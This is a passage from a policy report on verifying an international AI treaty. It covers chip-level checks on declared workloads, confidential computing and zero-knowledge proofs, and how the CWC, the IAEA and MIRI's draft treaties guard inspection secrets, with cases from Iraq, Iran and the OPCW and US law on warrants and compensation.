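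The other technique uses electrical measurements to detect work that differs from what the operator has declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current of a single Nvidia chip during permitted work and flagged any later departure from that pattern. The method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But it depends on a reference recording that contains only permitted work. When Kimpson mixed 18 short stretches of training into the 340 recordings that set the alarm level, the method missed one kind of disguised training entirely and gave no warning that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the reference recording closely.

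### Confidential computing

Confidential computing puts the barrier inside the chip. Some processors can create a sealed area that keeps data encrypted and runs only approved code. The chip then signs a statement of which code and model it has loaded, using a secret key stored in the hardware. Inspectors check the signature and learn what is running without seeing the model's weights.

Cloud companies already sell confidential computing to customers who want to keep their data hidden from the provider. Harack and colleagues base one of their two verification schemes on it. The chips would produce signed commitments to the code and data they used, and the neutral data centre would check these later. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, found that Google Cloud offers confidential computing for general purposes but not for its Gemini models. Anthropic and OpenAI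 do not document it for theirs. The paper estimates that if companies were required to use it, they could comply within two to three years.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers that the research group FAR.AI helped organise, reports that current versions are typically unsuitable for large training runs and the biggest models. They also provide little protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip, and under a treaty that attacker might own the building. An operator who extracted the secret key could sign false statements about any workload. Tamper-proof enclosures around the servers would make the key harder to extract.

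Users must also trust the company that designed the chip and whoever manages its keys. That is reasonable for a bank renting servers, but it is a poor basis for an agreement between the United States and China. China would have to believe that an American chip company would resist pressure from Washington, and the United States would have to believe the same about Huawei and Beijing. Cankaya expects neither country to believe this. Confidential computing is more useful as one check among several, or between allies.

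### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a classic illustration, Anna wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, which look identical to him, have different colours. The friend holds them behind his back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna tells him whether he swapped them. If she were guessing, she would be right half the time, so 20 correct answers in a row would happen by luck only about once in a million attempts. After such a run, the friend is convinced that the colours differ, but he still does not know which ball is which colour.

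For AI, the developer first commits to the weights with a hash. Software turns the model's calculation into a long list of equations and produces a proof that they all hold for the hidden weights and the stated answer. The inspectors use their own computer to check whether the proof is valid, without having to trust the developer's chips or bring outside equipment near the weights. Cankaya would replace the audit cluster with such proofs if they became practical.

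The proof itself leaks almost nothing, but the statement it proves may reveal a secret. Proving that a run used a certain number of FLOP, for example, reveals that number, so the developer should prove only that it was below the limit. A state could exploit mistakes in the proof software to make a false statement pass, or produce no proof for its hidden work. As with re-running, inspectors would still need to know how much computing took place in total.

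Speed has been the main obstacle. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that producing a proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude more computing than running the model. Researchers have narrowed the gap over the past two years, and the workshop summary describes real-time proofs for leading models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. Other researchers are working on proofs of how much computing a training run used. Random sampling would also reduce the computing needed, because a developer could prove 300 segments instead of millions.

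### How ready the tools are

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification and believe that each, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. If three independent layers each had a 70 per cent chance of catching a violation, together they would have a 97 per cent chance. The combined chance would be lower if the layers relied on the same guards or the same chip supplier.

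| Source | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Usable with relatively little preparation, but effectiveness unclear |
| Baker and colleagues | Chip features, taps and sensors | States could probably evade them until research makes substantial progress |
| Harack and colleagues | Devices outside the AI chips | Perhaps several months of focused effort |
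| Harack and colleagues | New features inside AI chips | Several years before enough chips have them |
| Harack and colleagues | Rules on data-centre computing as a whole | Not verifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Most methods | Years of research and development |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | A secure processor added to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test one version |

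The estimates of several months and five years are compatible because engineers can build a device long before two rival governments examine it, install it everywhere and agree on where to check its records. These estimates all date from 2024 and 2025. Since then, the mathematics of re-running deployed models has advanced quickly, but the supporting equipment has developed more slowly.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* cites a progress review in which Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, describes this imbalance. Amodo rates the security of re-run servers, the installation of taps and physical security as "not on track". Nobody had begun testing a re-run system for weaknesses by attacking it.

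One pilot project, described in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, combines network taps with the DiFR method on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, but the paper gives no results. In a second, the start-up Lucid is equipping two servers with a total of 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute, whose own experts will try to break the system over 18 months. Lucid will not see their test plan in advance, and the results will be published even if they are bad. These conditions make it a much better test than a company's own demonstration.

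Lucid admits that its system is not good enough for a treaty and that nobody knows how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips. The test used sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI drafts would leave unmonitored, so every site monitored under the treaty would be bigger than the test.

No one has published a reliable price for a full system. Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept one that costs less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. At MIRI's 2025 prices, the chips in a cluster of 5,000 H100s cost about $156 million, so a system to monitor them would need to cost less than about $16 million, and ideally less than $1.6 million.

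### Whether the tools must come first

Some researchers think an agreement can start without any of this equipment. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, which argues for whole-lab inspection, claims that inspectors could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide by questioning employees and examining the hardware by hand. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also holds that more physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Of the eight published proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include re-running declared work.

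Others want to build the tools now, because governments may refuse an agreement that exposes their secrets. Harack argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without exposing those secrets. Harack and colleagues point to the late Cold War, when better ways of verifying missiles expanded the deals negotiators could consider and eventually made the INF Treaty possible. Amodo reports that leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing AI development.

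Both sides accept that human inspectors could start sooner and that machines would expose less. They disagree about whether years of unrestricted AI development are more dangerous than a loss of secrets that might stop governments from signing at all. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years has good reason not to wait for a five-year research programme. A military planner who doubts that forecast has equally good reason to wait, because better equipment in the fifth year of an agreement can't make a training method secret again if it leaked in the first.

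A treaty could avoid some of this conflict by introducing its checks in stages. Inspectors could start immediately with counting chips and watching exits, which reveal relatively little. Reading the code of smaller training runs reveals much more. The parties could postpone this check until an audit cluster had withstood attacks by experts from both sides, since the smallest of these runs have, in MIRI's view, appeared harmless so far. In the meantime, the parties would have less warning of new training methods. They would also need a deadline, because a government that disliked inspections could otherwise delay the check by repeatedly finding fault with the equipment.

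## What happens to the information afterwards

Until machines can do the checking, inspectors will leave data centres with notes, photographs and memories. The inspecting body's rules determine who else learns what they know. The CWC has a detailed set of such rules, and the IAEA has a shorter set backed by staff regulations. The MIRI drafts cover this in a few sentences spread across several articles.

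### From an inspector's notebook to the OPCW's files

An inspector at a chemical plant might write down a reactor's temperature, which the company keeps secret because it makes the process cheap. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, part of the Chemical Weapons Convention, governs every later step in handling that information.

Inspectors may not record information they learn by chance that has no bearing on compliance. They may record it if it is relevant, and the inspected state can then declare it confidential. The Director-General must also treat it as confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to harm that state. An inspected company cannot declare information confidential itself and has to ask its government to do so.

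Inspectors should take as little confidential information off site as possible. Photographs and plans needed only for inspecting one plant can stay locked up there. At headquarters, staff should store information in a form that does not directly identify the plant, as far as verification allows. This would be harder for an AI inspectorate, because few sites have thousands of AI chips and the number of chips alone might identify a site.

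The OPCW (1997) adopted a longer confidentiality policy within weeks of the convention's entry into force. It classifies information as restricted, protected or highly protected. According to the OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008), the level depends mainly on how much damage a disclosure could do and how much advantage it could give the recipient. An unpublished training method would score highly on both. The Preparatory Commission for the OPCW had worked through drafts of the policy in advance, including rules for settling disputes over leaks. By contrast, none of the annexes that MIRI plans for training, chips and inspections is about confidentiality.

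Inside the OPCW, only staff who need the reactor temperature for their work may see it. Every job has a written description of the confidential information its holder may use. The OPCW tells the inspected state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see information about that state's sites. This gives the state time to object, although the annex does not expressly let it refuse the clearance.

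The inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. If necessary, staff must put it into a less sensitive form before it goes to anyone besides the secretariat and the inspected state. For example, "The reactor ran at 214 degrees" might become "the equipment matched the declared product". Other member states routinely receive each state's declarations and general reports on the results of verification. They must protect this information according to its classification and, if asked, explain to the OPCW how they do so. The public can learn general information that the member states' governing bodies have agreed to release, and anything else the inspected state agrees to release.

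The annex forbids staff to disclose secrets even after they leave, with no time limit. But the secrecy agreement each of them signs lasts only five years after the job ends. An AI treaty could copy the five-year term for training methods, most of which will be obsolete by then. Five years would be too short for a flaw in a chip that armies still use, or for the layout of a military site.

### The IAEA's narrower circle

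Article VII.F of the IAEA's founding statute forbids the Director General and staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work. This rule is subject to their responsibilities to the agency, so it does not stop them from reporting what they find to their superiors.

The standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, bars the International Atomic Energy Agency from giving information from inspections to "any State, organization or person", with two exceptions. The agency can give specific information to its Board of Governors, and to staff who need it for their duties, but only as far as the agency's work requires. It can also publish summaries about nuclear material if the board decides to and the states concerned agree. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the text.

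The agreement also requires the agency to ask for only the minimum information it needs. If a state considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to study the documents on the state's premises, and the state need not send a copy as long as the documents remain available there. An AI treaty could apply this rule almost word for word to training code.

Article 15 of the Additional Protocol requires the agency to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure. The regime must cover the handling of confidential information, staff employment terms and the procedure after a suspected breach. The board must approve it and review it periodically. Under Article 14, the arrangements for sending camera and sensor readings to headquarters must take account of commercial secrets and sensitive designs. MIRI's draft treaty would install similar cameras in data centres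 but has no equivalent rule.

A letter from Iran, which the IAEA published as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), quotes the agency's staff regulations. Employees may never use inside information for private advantage, and their duties continue after they leave. When they leave, they must confirm that they are not keeping any confidential safeguards documents.

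### Who receives the findings under the MIRI drafts

Under both MIRI drafts, inspectors on a challenge inspection must give the Executive Council only information pertinent to the agreement. The CWC has a similar rule for inspection reports, but in the MIRI drafts only the inspectors check what they have left out or put in. *Article IX* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies similarly requires reports on researchers and embedded auditors to keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible, and the November draft repeats this rule.

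For declared training runs, the September draft comes close to the IAEA's standard. The ISIA may not share information about a run unless it decides that the run violates the treaty. Article IV in *If Anyone Builds It* then requires it to give every member state enough information to judge for itself. This protects law-abiding companies well, but a company that breaks the rules could have its secrets shared with dozens of governments. How much the ISIA shares would depend on the violation. Proving that a run exceeded the FLOP limit might require releasing only the number of chips and the hours they ran, while proving that a developer had disguised one kind of training as another might require releasing code.

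Such evidence could help other states repeat the violation. The ISIA could prevent this by showing the code to the Council's technical experts in a closed room and sending everyone else a verdict with reasons. But states outside the Council would then have to trust the verdict, and the drafters evidently wanted to avoid that.

Under Article X of the November draft, by contrast, the CTB gives the United States and China all the information it "receives or generates", including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. It "does not filter or withhold information" from them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the CTB as a neutral consolidator of information that follows the IAEA's example. The comparison is misleading because the IAEA's standard agreement forbids the agency to give inspection data to individual states.

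Scher and colleagues want the CTB to share all its data because they believe the US and Chinese governments will each insist on reaching their own conclusions from their own analysis. If the CTB could hold back data, either government might suspect that the other's nationals on its staff were hiding a violation. Complete sharing removes that suspicion, but it also weakens the rule that inspectors pass on only what is pertinent, because the Council initially consists of the same two governments. If the inspectors send the Council a two-page summary and the CTB a full set of notes, both governments get the full notes.

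The rule could also discourage members from sharing intelligence with the CTB. Suppose French intelligence learns of a hidden data centre in China. If it told the CTB, the CTB would have to pass the report to China, which could then look for the informant. France would probably tell the United States privately instead, and other members would have to rely on whatever the United States chose to do. MIRI's commentary on Article IX recommends the "third party rule" of intelligence alliances, under which nobody passes on shared information without the permission of the agency that supplied it, but the CTB could not follow both that rule and Article X.

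### Whether a model is safe from the two governments

Under Article XIII of the November draft, states "will not gain access to AI models they did not train" unless the owner agrees. But the CTB can request checkpoint files under Article IV, and Article X, read literally, requires it to forward those files to Washington and Beijing.

A lawyer for the developer would argue that a specific rule about models overrides a general rule about information. The list in Article X supports this, because it names declarations, reports and registers but not models. A lawyer for the United States or China could reply that the list is open-ended, that "all" allows no exceptions, and that Article XIII is about tests, whereas the CTB collects checkpoints to monitor training. The developer has the better argument, because the promise in Article XIII covers all member states and makes no exception for those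 two. On the governments' reading, the promise would restrain every government except theirs. But the same two governments would judge any dispute.

Information about the weights is not safe even if the weights themselves are. Article XIII lets the CTB give officials a summary of its test results, and MIRI's *Summary* describes the details as "secret by default". But the CTB generates the test results, so the United States and China would apparently receive the details, which would be secret only from everyone else.

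The training code and data matter more, because anyone with both and 5,000 H100s could repeat a run of 10^23 FLOP in less than six hours. The resulting model might not be identical, but it would probably be about as capable. The agreement would require approval for the repeat run, so neither government could do this openly for commercial gain. But either government could still study the code and data and use the ideas elsewhere. The code and data would be less useful if the developer had built the model by further training an older private one, because the copier would also need the older model's weights.

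The developer's best protection is the option to have inspectors review code and data at the training site, because the CTB cannot forward a file it never received. But the same article requires the report before a run to include all code and data, so the drafters need to make clear that showing them on site is enough. They could also explicitly exclude model weights, code and training data from Article X and let the two governments send experts to the site if they doubt a finding.

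### A company in a third country

A French developer would be worse off than an American or Chinese one, because both governments receiving its information would be foreign. France would have no matching right to see American or Chinese declarations, though it might receive some sensitive information if the Council chose to invite it to a closed discussion. The French developer's information could also reach other governments that the Council consults in this way.

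Under Article X, the sharing is meant to support the two countries' independent verification, but the article does not forbid other uses. An American official could tell an American company how its French rival had cut its training costs without clearly breaking the agreement. The CWC at least requires states to protect the information they receive according to its classification. Adding a similar duty to the November draft, along with a ban on passing information to companies, would give France a clear violation to complain about and make honest officials more careful, though it would not stop a determined intelligence service.

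The September draft treats countries more equally. A French company's data, like an American company's, would stay with the ISIA unless the agency found a violation.

Some American and Chinese companies might also be uneasy about the November rule, since it would expose them to the other country's government. But their own governments could veto the CTB's decisions and retaliate if a secret leaked, neither of which France could do within the agreement.

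### Disclosure to reduce the risk of extinction

Both drafts let the Director-General share detailed information with member states or the public if this "may be necessary" to reduce the chance of human extinction from AI. This wording, from Article XIII of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, sets a low threshold. MIRI's *Summary* describes a stricter one, in which the Director-General must judge the release necessary. Neither draft requires the Director-General to warn the model's owner, hear its objections or consider a less revealing disclosure.

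The exception is sensible because the CTB might discover that a simple way of prompting makes many old models far more dangerous, and governments would need to know quickly so that they could restrict those models. Requiring consent from the owner, or from the state concerned as the CWC does for confidential information, would let a single company or government block the warning.

But publishing the prompting method would also teach it to anyone who wanted to misuse it. The Director-General would have to weigh these effects, perhaps in a few hours and with little evidence. Security researchers face a similar problem with software flaws and often tell the manufacturer before the public. The drafts could require the Director-General to first tell the smallest group able to act on the information, and to publish details only if that failed.

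Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA as a precedent, since it publishes detailed reports on nuclear developments despite its secrecy rules. Those reports show that an agency can inform the public and still keep secrets. But they only weakly support this exception, because under the standard safeguards agreement the IAEA needs the consent of the states concerned even to publish summaries about their nuclear material.

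In the November draft, either the United States or China could veto a release of information, but neither could make the information secret again once it was public.

### Whistleblowers and secrecy contracts

Engineers at AI companies often sign agreements not to reveal what they work on. Both drafts void these agreements where they would prevent someone from reporting a violation. The draft in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies protects employees, contractors, suppliers, public officials and anyone else with important information. They must act in good faith and have credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation, or about another activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction. Member states must not dismiss, threaten or prosecute them, and must offer them asylum.

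A treaty that depends on people inside secret projects to report violations needs some way to protect them. The IAEA's system encourages internal reporting, but Scher and colleagues note that nothing in it protects informants from retaliation by their government. An engineer who could lose their career or go to prison for reporting a hidden training run would have good reason to stay silent.

The clause is very broad, though. A whistleblower can report to the inspecting body "or a Party", which means any member government. An American engineer could therefore take evidence to the Chinese embassy, and the United States would have promised not to prosecute. The clause also doesn't limit the report to what is needed to show the violation. Someone who suspected a run had exceeded the FLOP limit could hand over the entire code base along with the usage records. An engineer might do this in the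 honest belief that the code was relevant, but a spy could claim the same belief.

A narrower clause could protect people who report to the inspecting body first, and let them approach another government only if nobody responded within a fixed time. It could also require them to leave out weights and code unless these were needed to show the violation. These limits would deter some genuine whistleblowers, who may have no time to sort their documents, so a treaty should not punish honest mistakes about what to include.

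The November draft endangers whistleblowers. The CTB must protect their identities and reveal them only when "strictly necessary", but it must also give the United States and China everything it receives. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret project in China, the CTB would have to send the report to Beijing. It could remove the engineer's name, arguing that its specific duty to protect identities comes first. But if few people knew about the project, details in the report might still identify the engineer, even if the report came through the anonymous channel. The September draft has no general duty to share, so the ISIA could keep the whole report to itself while it investigated.

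### Penalties for an inspector who leaks

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Director-General must promptly investigate if there are sufficient signs of a leak or if a member state alleges one, and must discipline staff who have broken the rules. International officials normally have immunity from national courts, but the Director-General can waive this immunity in serious cases so that a country can prosecute.

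A separate commission considers breaches that involve both a member state and the OPCW. Companies do not bring cases there themselves, so a firm would need its government's help. The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff. Even if everyone agreed that an inspector had sold a firm's reactor temperature to a competitor, the firm could not expect compensation from the OPCW and would have to seek whatever remedy a national court could offer.

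Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks, but neither INFCIRC/153's confidentiality clause nor Article 15 of the Additional Protocol specifies any. Article 15 requires a procedure for handling breaches and leaves the consequences to the agency's internal rules and to national law.

| Regime | Who may receive confidential details | Duty after staff leave | Consequence of an inspector's leak |
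|---|---|---|---|
| CWC | Staff who need them; other states under classification rules | Permanent, with a secrecy agreement for five years | Investigation, discipline and possible loss of immunity |
| IAEA | Staff who need them; the board where necessary | Permanent | A breach procedure, with no penalty named in the protocol |
| September 2025 MIRI draft | The ISIA; all members if a declared run breaks the treaty | None stated | None stated |
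| November 2025 MIRI draft | The CTB, the United States and China | None stated | None stated |

The MIRI drafts make one kind of leak, revealing a whistleblower's identity without authority, a treaty violation that the Executive Council handles under Article XI. But in the November draft, the remedies in that article are designed for states. The Council can order more monitoring, take away AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions, which can include military force. None of these is a sensible response to one inspector who sold a file. Miotti's treaty has no secrecy clause and therefore no penalty for breaching secrecy.

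The omission matters most in the November draft, because many inspectors would work for the American or Chinese government. An international agency can dismiss an employee who leaks, but the CTB could only ask a government to punish its inspector. That government might have ordered the leak, and it could veto any finding against itself. A treaty could at least require every inspector to sign a personal secrecy agreement, require each state to make leaks a crime, and bar states from voting on cases about their own inspectors.

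Penalties also work only if someone can trace the leak. A log can record who opened a file, but not who described a training method in conversation.

### Intelligence gathering in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations created a special commission, UNSCOM, to oversee the elimination of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It had few experts of its own, so governments lent it staff and equipment. Iraq complained for years that some of these staff were spies.

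In January 1999, US officials told American newspapers that intelligence officers had worked undercover in UNSCOM's teams. The inspectors had been intercepting Iraqi communications to find out how Iraq was hiding weapons, and American agencies had helped them. The US government maintained that its purpose was to help the inspectors, but critics alleged that it had also collected information for its own military use, including the bombing of Iraq in December 1998.

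Both could be true, because the people guarding Saddam Hussein also helped hide the weapons programmes. An intercepted conversation about moving documents might reveal where he slept. Coe and Vaynman found that Iraq had obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared this use. The case is strong evidence that a government with access to an inspectorate's raw data will be tempted to use it for other purposes.

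In December 1999, the UN Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan. The November MIRI draft would instead use national inspectors and openly give the data to two intelligence services, so neither would need to infiltrate the inspections. This is more honest, and the United States and China would at least be equally exposed to each other. A third country would be in much the same position as Iraq, although it would have joined voluntarily.

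### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

Iran has accused the IAEA of failing to protect Iranian secrets since at least September 2005, when it complained that Western media were publishing the Director General's reports before the board met. It also asked the agency to consider the threat of armed attacks on its nuclear sites. After the nuclear deal of July 2015, the agency's chief, Yukiya Amano, assured Iran's parliament that he would not disclose confidential information, according to Tasnim's *IAEA Not to Disclose Confidential Information, Amano Says in Iran*.

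In a letter of February 2021, Iran made several complaints. One was that the agency's official reports contain far too much detail, such as amounts of nuclear material in grams and descriptions of how plants are built. Iran had agreed to the publication of total amounts and a list of facilities. It also objected that the board makes reports public without Iran's consent.

Iran also complained about access to the website on which the agency distributes reports to governments. It counted more than 1,000 users, including people who had left their diplomatic posts but still had working accounts. A long distribution list can make a leak likely even if the rules are good and almost everyone on the list is trustworthy. If each of 1,000 users independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be 63 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for 20 users.

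Iran also accuses Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, of breaking his duty of secrecy after he left. In the letter, Iran asks for an investigation but cites no particular document or statement that he disclosed.

The letter does not prove that IAEA staff leaked anything, and Iran suggests that the reports may reach the press through member states. Iran's legal argument about publication is stronger, because the safeguards agreement requires consent before the agency publishes summaries about nuclear material. Its argument about detail is harder to judge, because the agency is allowed to give its board whatever specific information is necessary, and a board deciding whether Iran has broken its promises may well need exact figures. The Security Council had also asked for regular reports on the 2015 deal.

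Iran proposed remedies including a confidentiality commission like the OPCW's, a ban on publishing reports without its consent, and a rule that only board members could see them. In October 2021, an Iranian spokesman again protested that the agency's reports were too detailed, according to Iran's state news agency, IRNA (2021).

The dispute escalated in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency the following month. The attacks make Iran's old warning about armed attack look reasonable, but they do not show that inspection data helped anyone choose the targets, since satellites and spies could have found the same buildings. At the end of 2025, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies still listed Iran's Additional Protocol, signed in 2003, as not in force.

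An AI inspectorate should expect similar accusations, some sincere and some made as excuses to keep inspectors out. It could answer them more easily if it had a short distribution list, an agreed standard for how much detail a report needs, and an independent body to examine complaints. The IAEA's rules include procedures for handling breaches, but Iran evidently did not trust the agency to investigate itself.

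### Spies and leakers at the OPCW

In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague with equipment for hacking its Wi-Fi network. The Dutch government expelled them and published the evidence that October. Russia denied the accusation. The attempt failed, but it shows that a capable state thought the inspectorate's files were worth stealing.

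Russia did obtain some confidential information by another route. *Denying the Obvious*, published by Al-Bab, a website about the Arab world, says that Russia secretly acquired a Swiss laboratory's report for the OPCW on samples from the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then quoted the report in public. There is no public record of how Russia got it. AI inspections have a similar weak point if the inspectorate sends code or test results to outside laboratories, because it then has to protect every laboratory it uses.

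The best-documented leak by insiders followed the OPCW's investigation of the chemical attack on Douma. In May 2019, a group of academics posted on its website an internal engineering assessment of two gas cylinders found in Douma. The Director-General opened an inquiry two months later, and the *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) concluded that two former inspectors had broken their duty of confidentiality.

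Supporters of the leakers saw them as whistleblowers. Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) reports that sympathetic outlets quoted a man known as "Alex" as saying that most of the Douma team considered the official reports scientifically poor and "possibly fraudulent". In a document circulated by the United Nations (2020), Russia alleged that the OPCW had suppressed information and shut out nearly all the experts who had visited Douma. The Director-General stood by the official findings. The investigation's finding that secrecy was breached does not show whether the leakers' criticism was right.

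The argument continued after the inquiry, and in April 2020 the Syrian Mission to the OPCW sent the secretariat a list of questions about the inquiry (*Note Verbal*, 2020). Governments that disliked the Douma findings had an obvious interest in treating the leak as proof of a cover-up, as did the OPCW in treating it as misconduct. An outside panel might have been more convincing to states that had not taken sides.

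MIRI's whistleblower clause might partly protect an AI inspector in a similar position. An inspector who believed that the CTB had hidden evidence of a banned training run could take that evidence to a member government, because the clause covers anyone with important information about a violation. The clause would not cover posting the evidence on a public website, because it protects only reports to the coalition or a member state.

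These OPCW cases concern politically contentious investigations, not trade secrets from ordinary chemical plants. The OPCW has made thousands of routine inspections, and companies have continued to admit its inspectors. This is encouraging but limited evidence that no secret has escaped, because a firm whose rival suddenly improves a process may never learn whether the idea came from an inspector, a former employee or the rival's own laboratory. AI training methods would be even harder to trace, since engineers often move between companies and several teams may find the same improvement independently.

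## How national law protects companies and governments

A treaty binds states, but companies own most of the buildings that AI inspectors would need to enter. A government that agrees to admit inspectors still needs a national law to require the owners to let them in, and the owners keep whatever rights the country's constitution provides. Daley expects laboratories, cloud providers and chip manufacturers to carry out much of any AI agreement under national law, and notes that each has different secrets and incentives.

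The CWC obliges its members to pass such laws. The MIRI drafts leave the subject almost entirely to governments. Scher and colleagues expect states to combine new legal powers with existing ones, such as the United States' powers to inspect nuclear facilities, control exports and restrict the publication of nuclear research. To guard against authoritarian abuse, they suggest limiting new powers through narrow wording, transparency and controls shared between countries. Their discussion does not mention search warrants or payment for leaked trade secrets.

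The U.S. Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. Under one condition in the resolution (U.S. Senate, 1997), nothing in the convention requires the United States to do anything its constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States". Congress passed the CWC Implementation Act the following year and a similar law for the Additional Protocol in 2006.

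### Consent and search warrants

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and companies against unreasonable searches. The 1998 act therefore requires the government to ask for the owner's consent before an inspection. The owner can refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government must persuade a judge to issue a warrant, usually at a hearing without the owner.

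For a routine inspection, the government needs only an administrative warrant, which does not require suspicion. A judge must issue one promptly if the government swears that the site is subject to routine inspection, that the OPCW chose it by the agreed procedure, and that the visit will stay within the agreed limits.

In the United States, a challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant. The government must show probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing the search will find evidence of a crime, and describe exactly what inspectors will search. It must also give the judge the requesting state's evidence. The judge may therefore have to assess the accusation, which the OPCW's Director-General does not do. As a result, a request could satisfy the treaty and still fail in court.

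If Congress applied the same rules to AI, it would first have to make unapproved training runs a crime, because otherwise a judge could not find probable cause that a crime had occurred. The evidence would also have to be fairly specific. Satellite images and a credible whistleblower might be enough, but unusual electricity use probably would not be. The earlier example of 1,000 clusters had 52 false alarms a year, so if there were also one real violation, only about 2 per cent of alarms would be genuine.

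The U.S. law on the Additional Protocol offers a way round this problem. The government can get an administrative warrant for complementary access either by showing probable cause or by following a "reasonable general administrative plan based upon specific neutral criteria". A published electricity threshold that applied equally to every large data centre might count as such a plan. If so, it would help the government get warrants for inspections under the automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose, though an inspection of a suspected secret site might still need stronger evidence.

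Continuous monitoring fits warrants less well, because a warrant normally authorises a particular search for a limited time. The Supreme Court allows some inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and vehicle scrapyards. Congress could instead license large chip clusters and make monitoring a condition of the licence. The 1998 act would be a bad model for this, because the U.S. Code bars the government from requiring anyone, as a condition of a contract or benefit, to waive constitutional rights in connection with the CWC.

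Under the 1998 act, the United States and the OPCW can also conclude a facility agreement for a particular site, which lists the areas, equipment, computers and records that inspectors may examine and those they may not. According to the U.S. Code, the owner can help prepare for the negotiations and, as far as practicable, observe them. Such agreements would suit data centres well. An AI company could use one to settle, before any inspector arrives, where cameras point and which screens stay on. The company could still withhold consent to a particular inspection.

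The act excludes research, pricing, personnel and patent data from inspections unless the convention requires access to it. Chemical inspectors can do a great deal without research data, but AI inspectors might need it to determine whether a training run used a forbidden method. An AI treaty would therefore have to name the records that inspectors can see. Otherwise a company could withhold almost everything about a run by calling it research.

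### Compensation for a leaked secret

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair payment. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as such property. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, a company can sue the US government in the Court of Federal Claims if an OPCW inspector's conduct amounts to a taking of its property.

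The U.S. Code requires the company to give notice of its claim at least a year before filing, so that the government can first seek redress through diplomacy. In court, the company must present enough evidence to support a finding that an inspector took or revealed its proprietary information without authorisation. The government then must disprove the claim, and it cannot plead sovereign immunity, the rule that normally protects a state from lawsuits. The court considers the information's value, how available it already was, and whether the technology emerged elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection.

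This last factor would help a company that could not trace a leak. The company could point to a rival that adopted its training method six months after the inspection, and the government would have to explain the timing. If the rival had found the method independently, the government might pay for a leak that never happened. The act sets no ceiling on compensation, and a leading developer could claim far more than a chemical plant.

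The act shifts the burden of proof only for disclosures *without authorisation*, but the November MIRI draft requires the CTB to share what it receives with China, so those disclosures would be authorised. An American developer whose code reached Beijing this way would have to argue that the treaty itself took its property, which is a much less familiar claim. A French developer would have to rely on French law.

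The 1998 act also punishes leakers. If the United States has to pay for a leak, the inspector responsible and any foreign company that knowingly encouraged the leak face at least ten years of sanctions, including blocked assets. A foreign government that encouraged it can lose American arms sales and aid for at least five years, though the president can waive these penalties for national security reasons. In some cases the United States must also refuse visas to the leaker's spouse and young children.

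The U.S. Senate also put pressure on the OPCW itself. If an employee's deliberate leak costs an American company money, the OPCW has 270 days to waive that person's immunity, starting when the president notifies Congress. If it doesn't, the United States withholds half its annual contribution until the OPCW does so or the president certifies that the company is satisfied.

These penalties are much tougher than any in the MIRI drafts and would make a private firm think carefully before buying an inspector's notes. Their weakness is that each government decides for itself whom to punish. If China passed a matching law, Washington and Beijing could end up sanctioning each other's inspectors over leaks that neither could prove, and qualified engineers might decline to become inspectors.

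### The right to refuse and the ban on exporting samples

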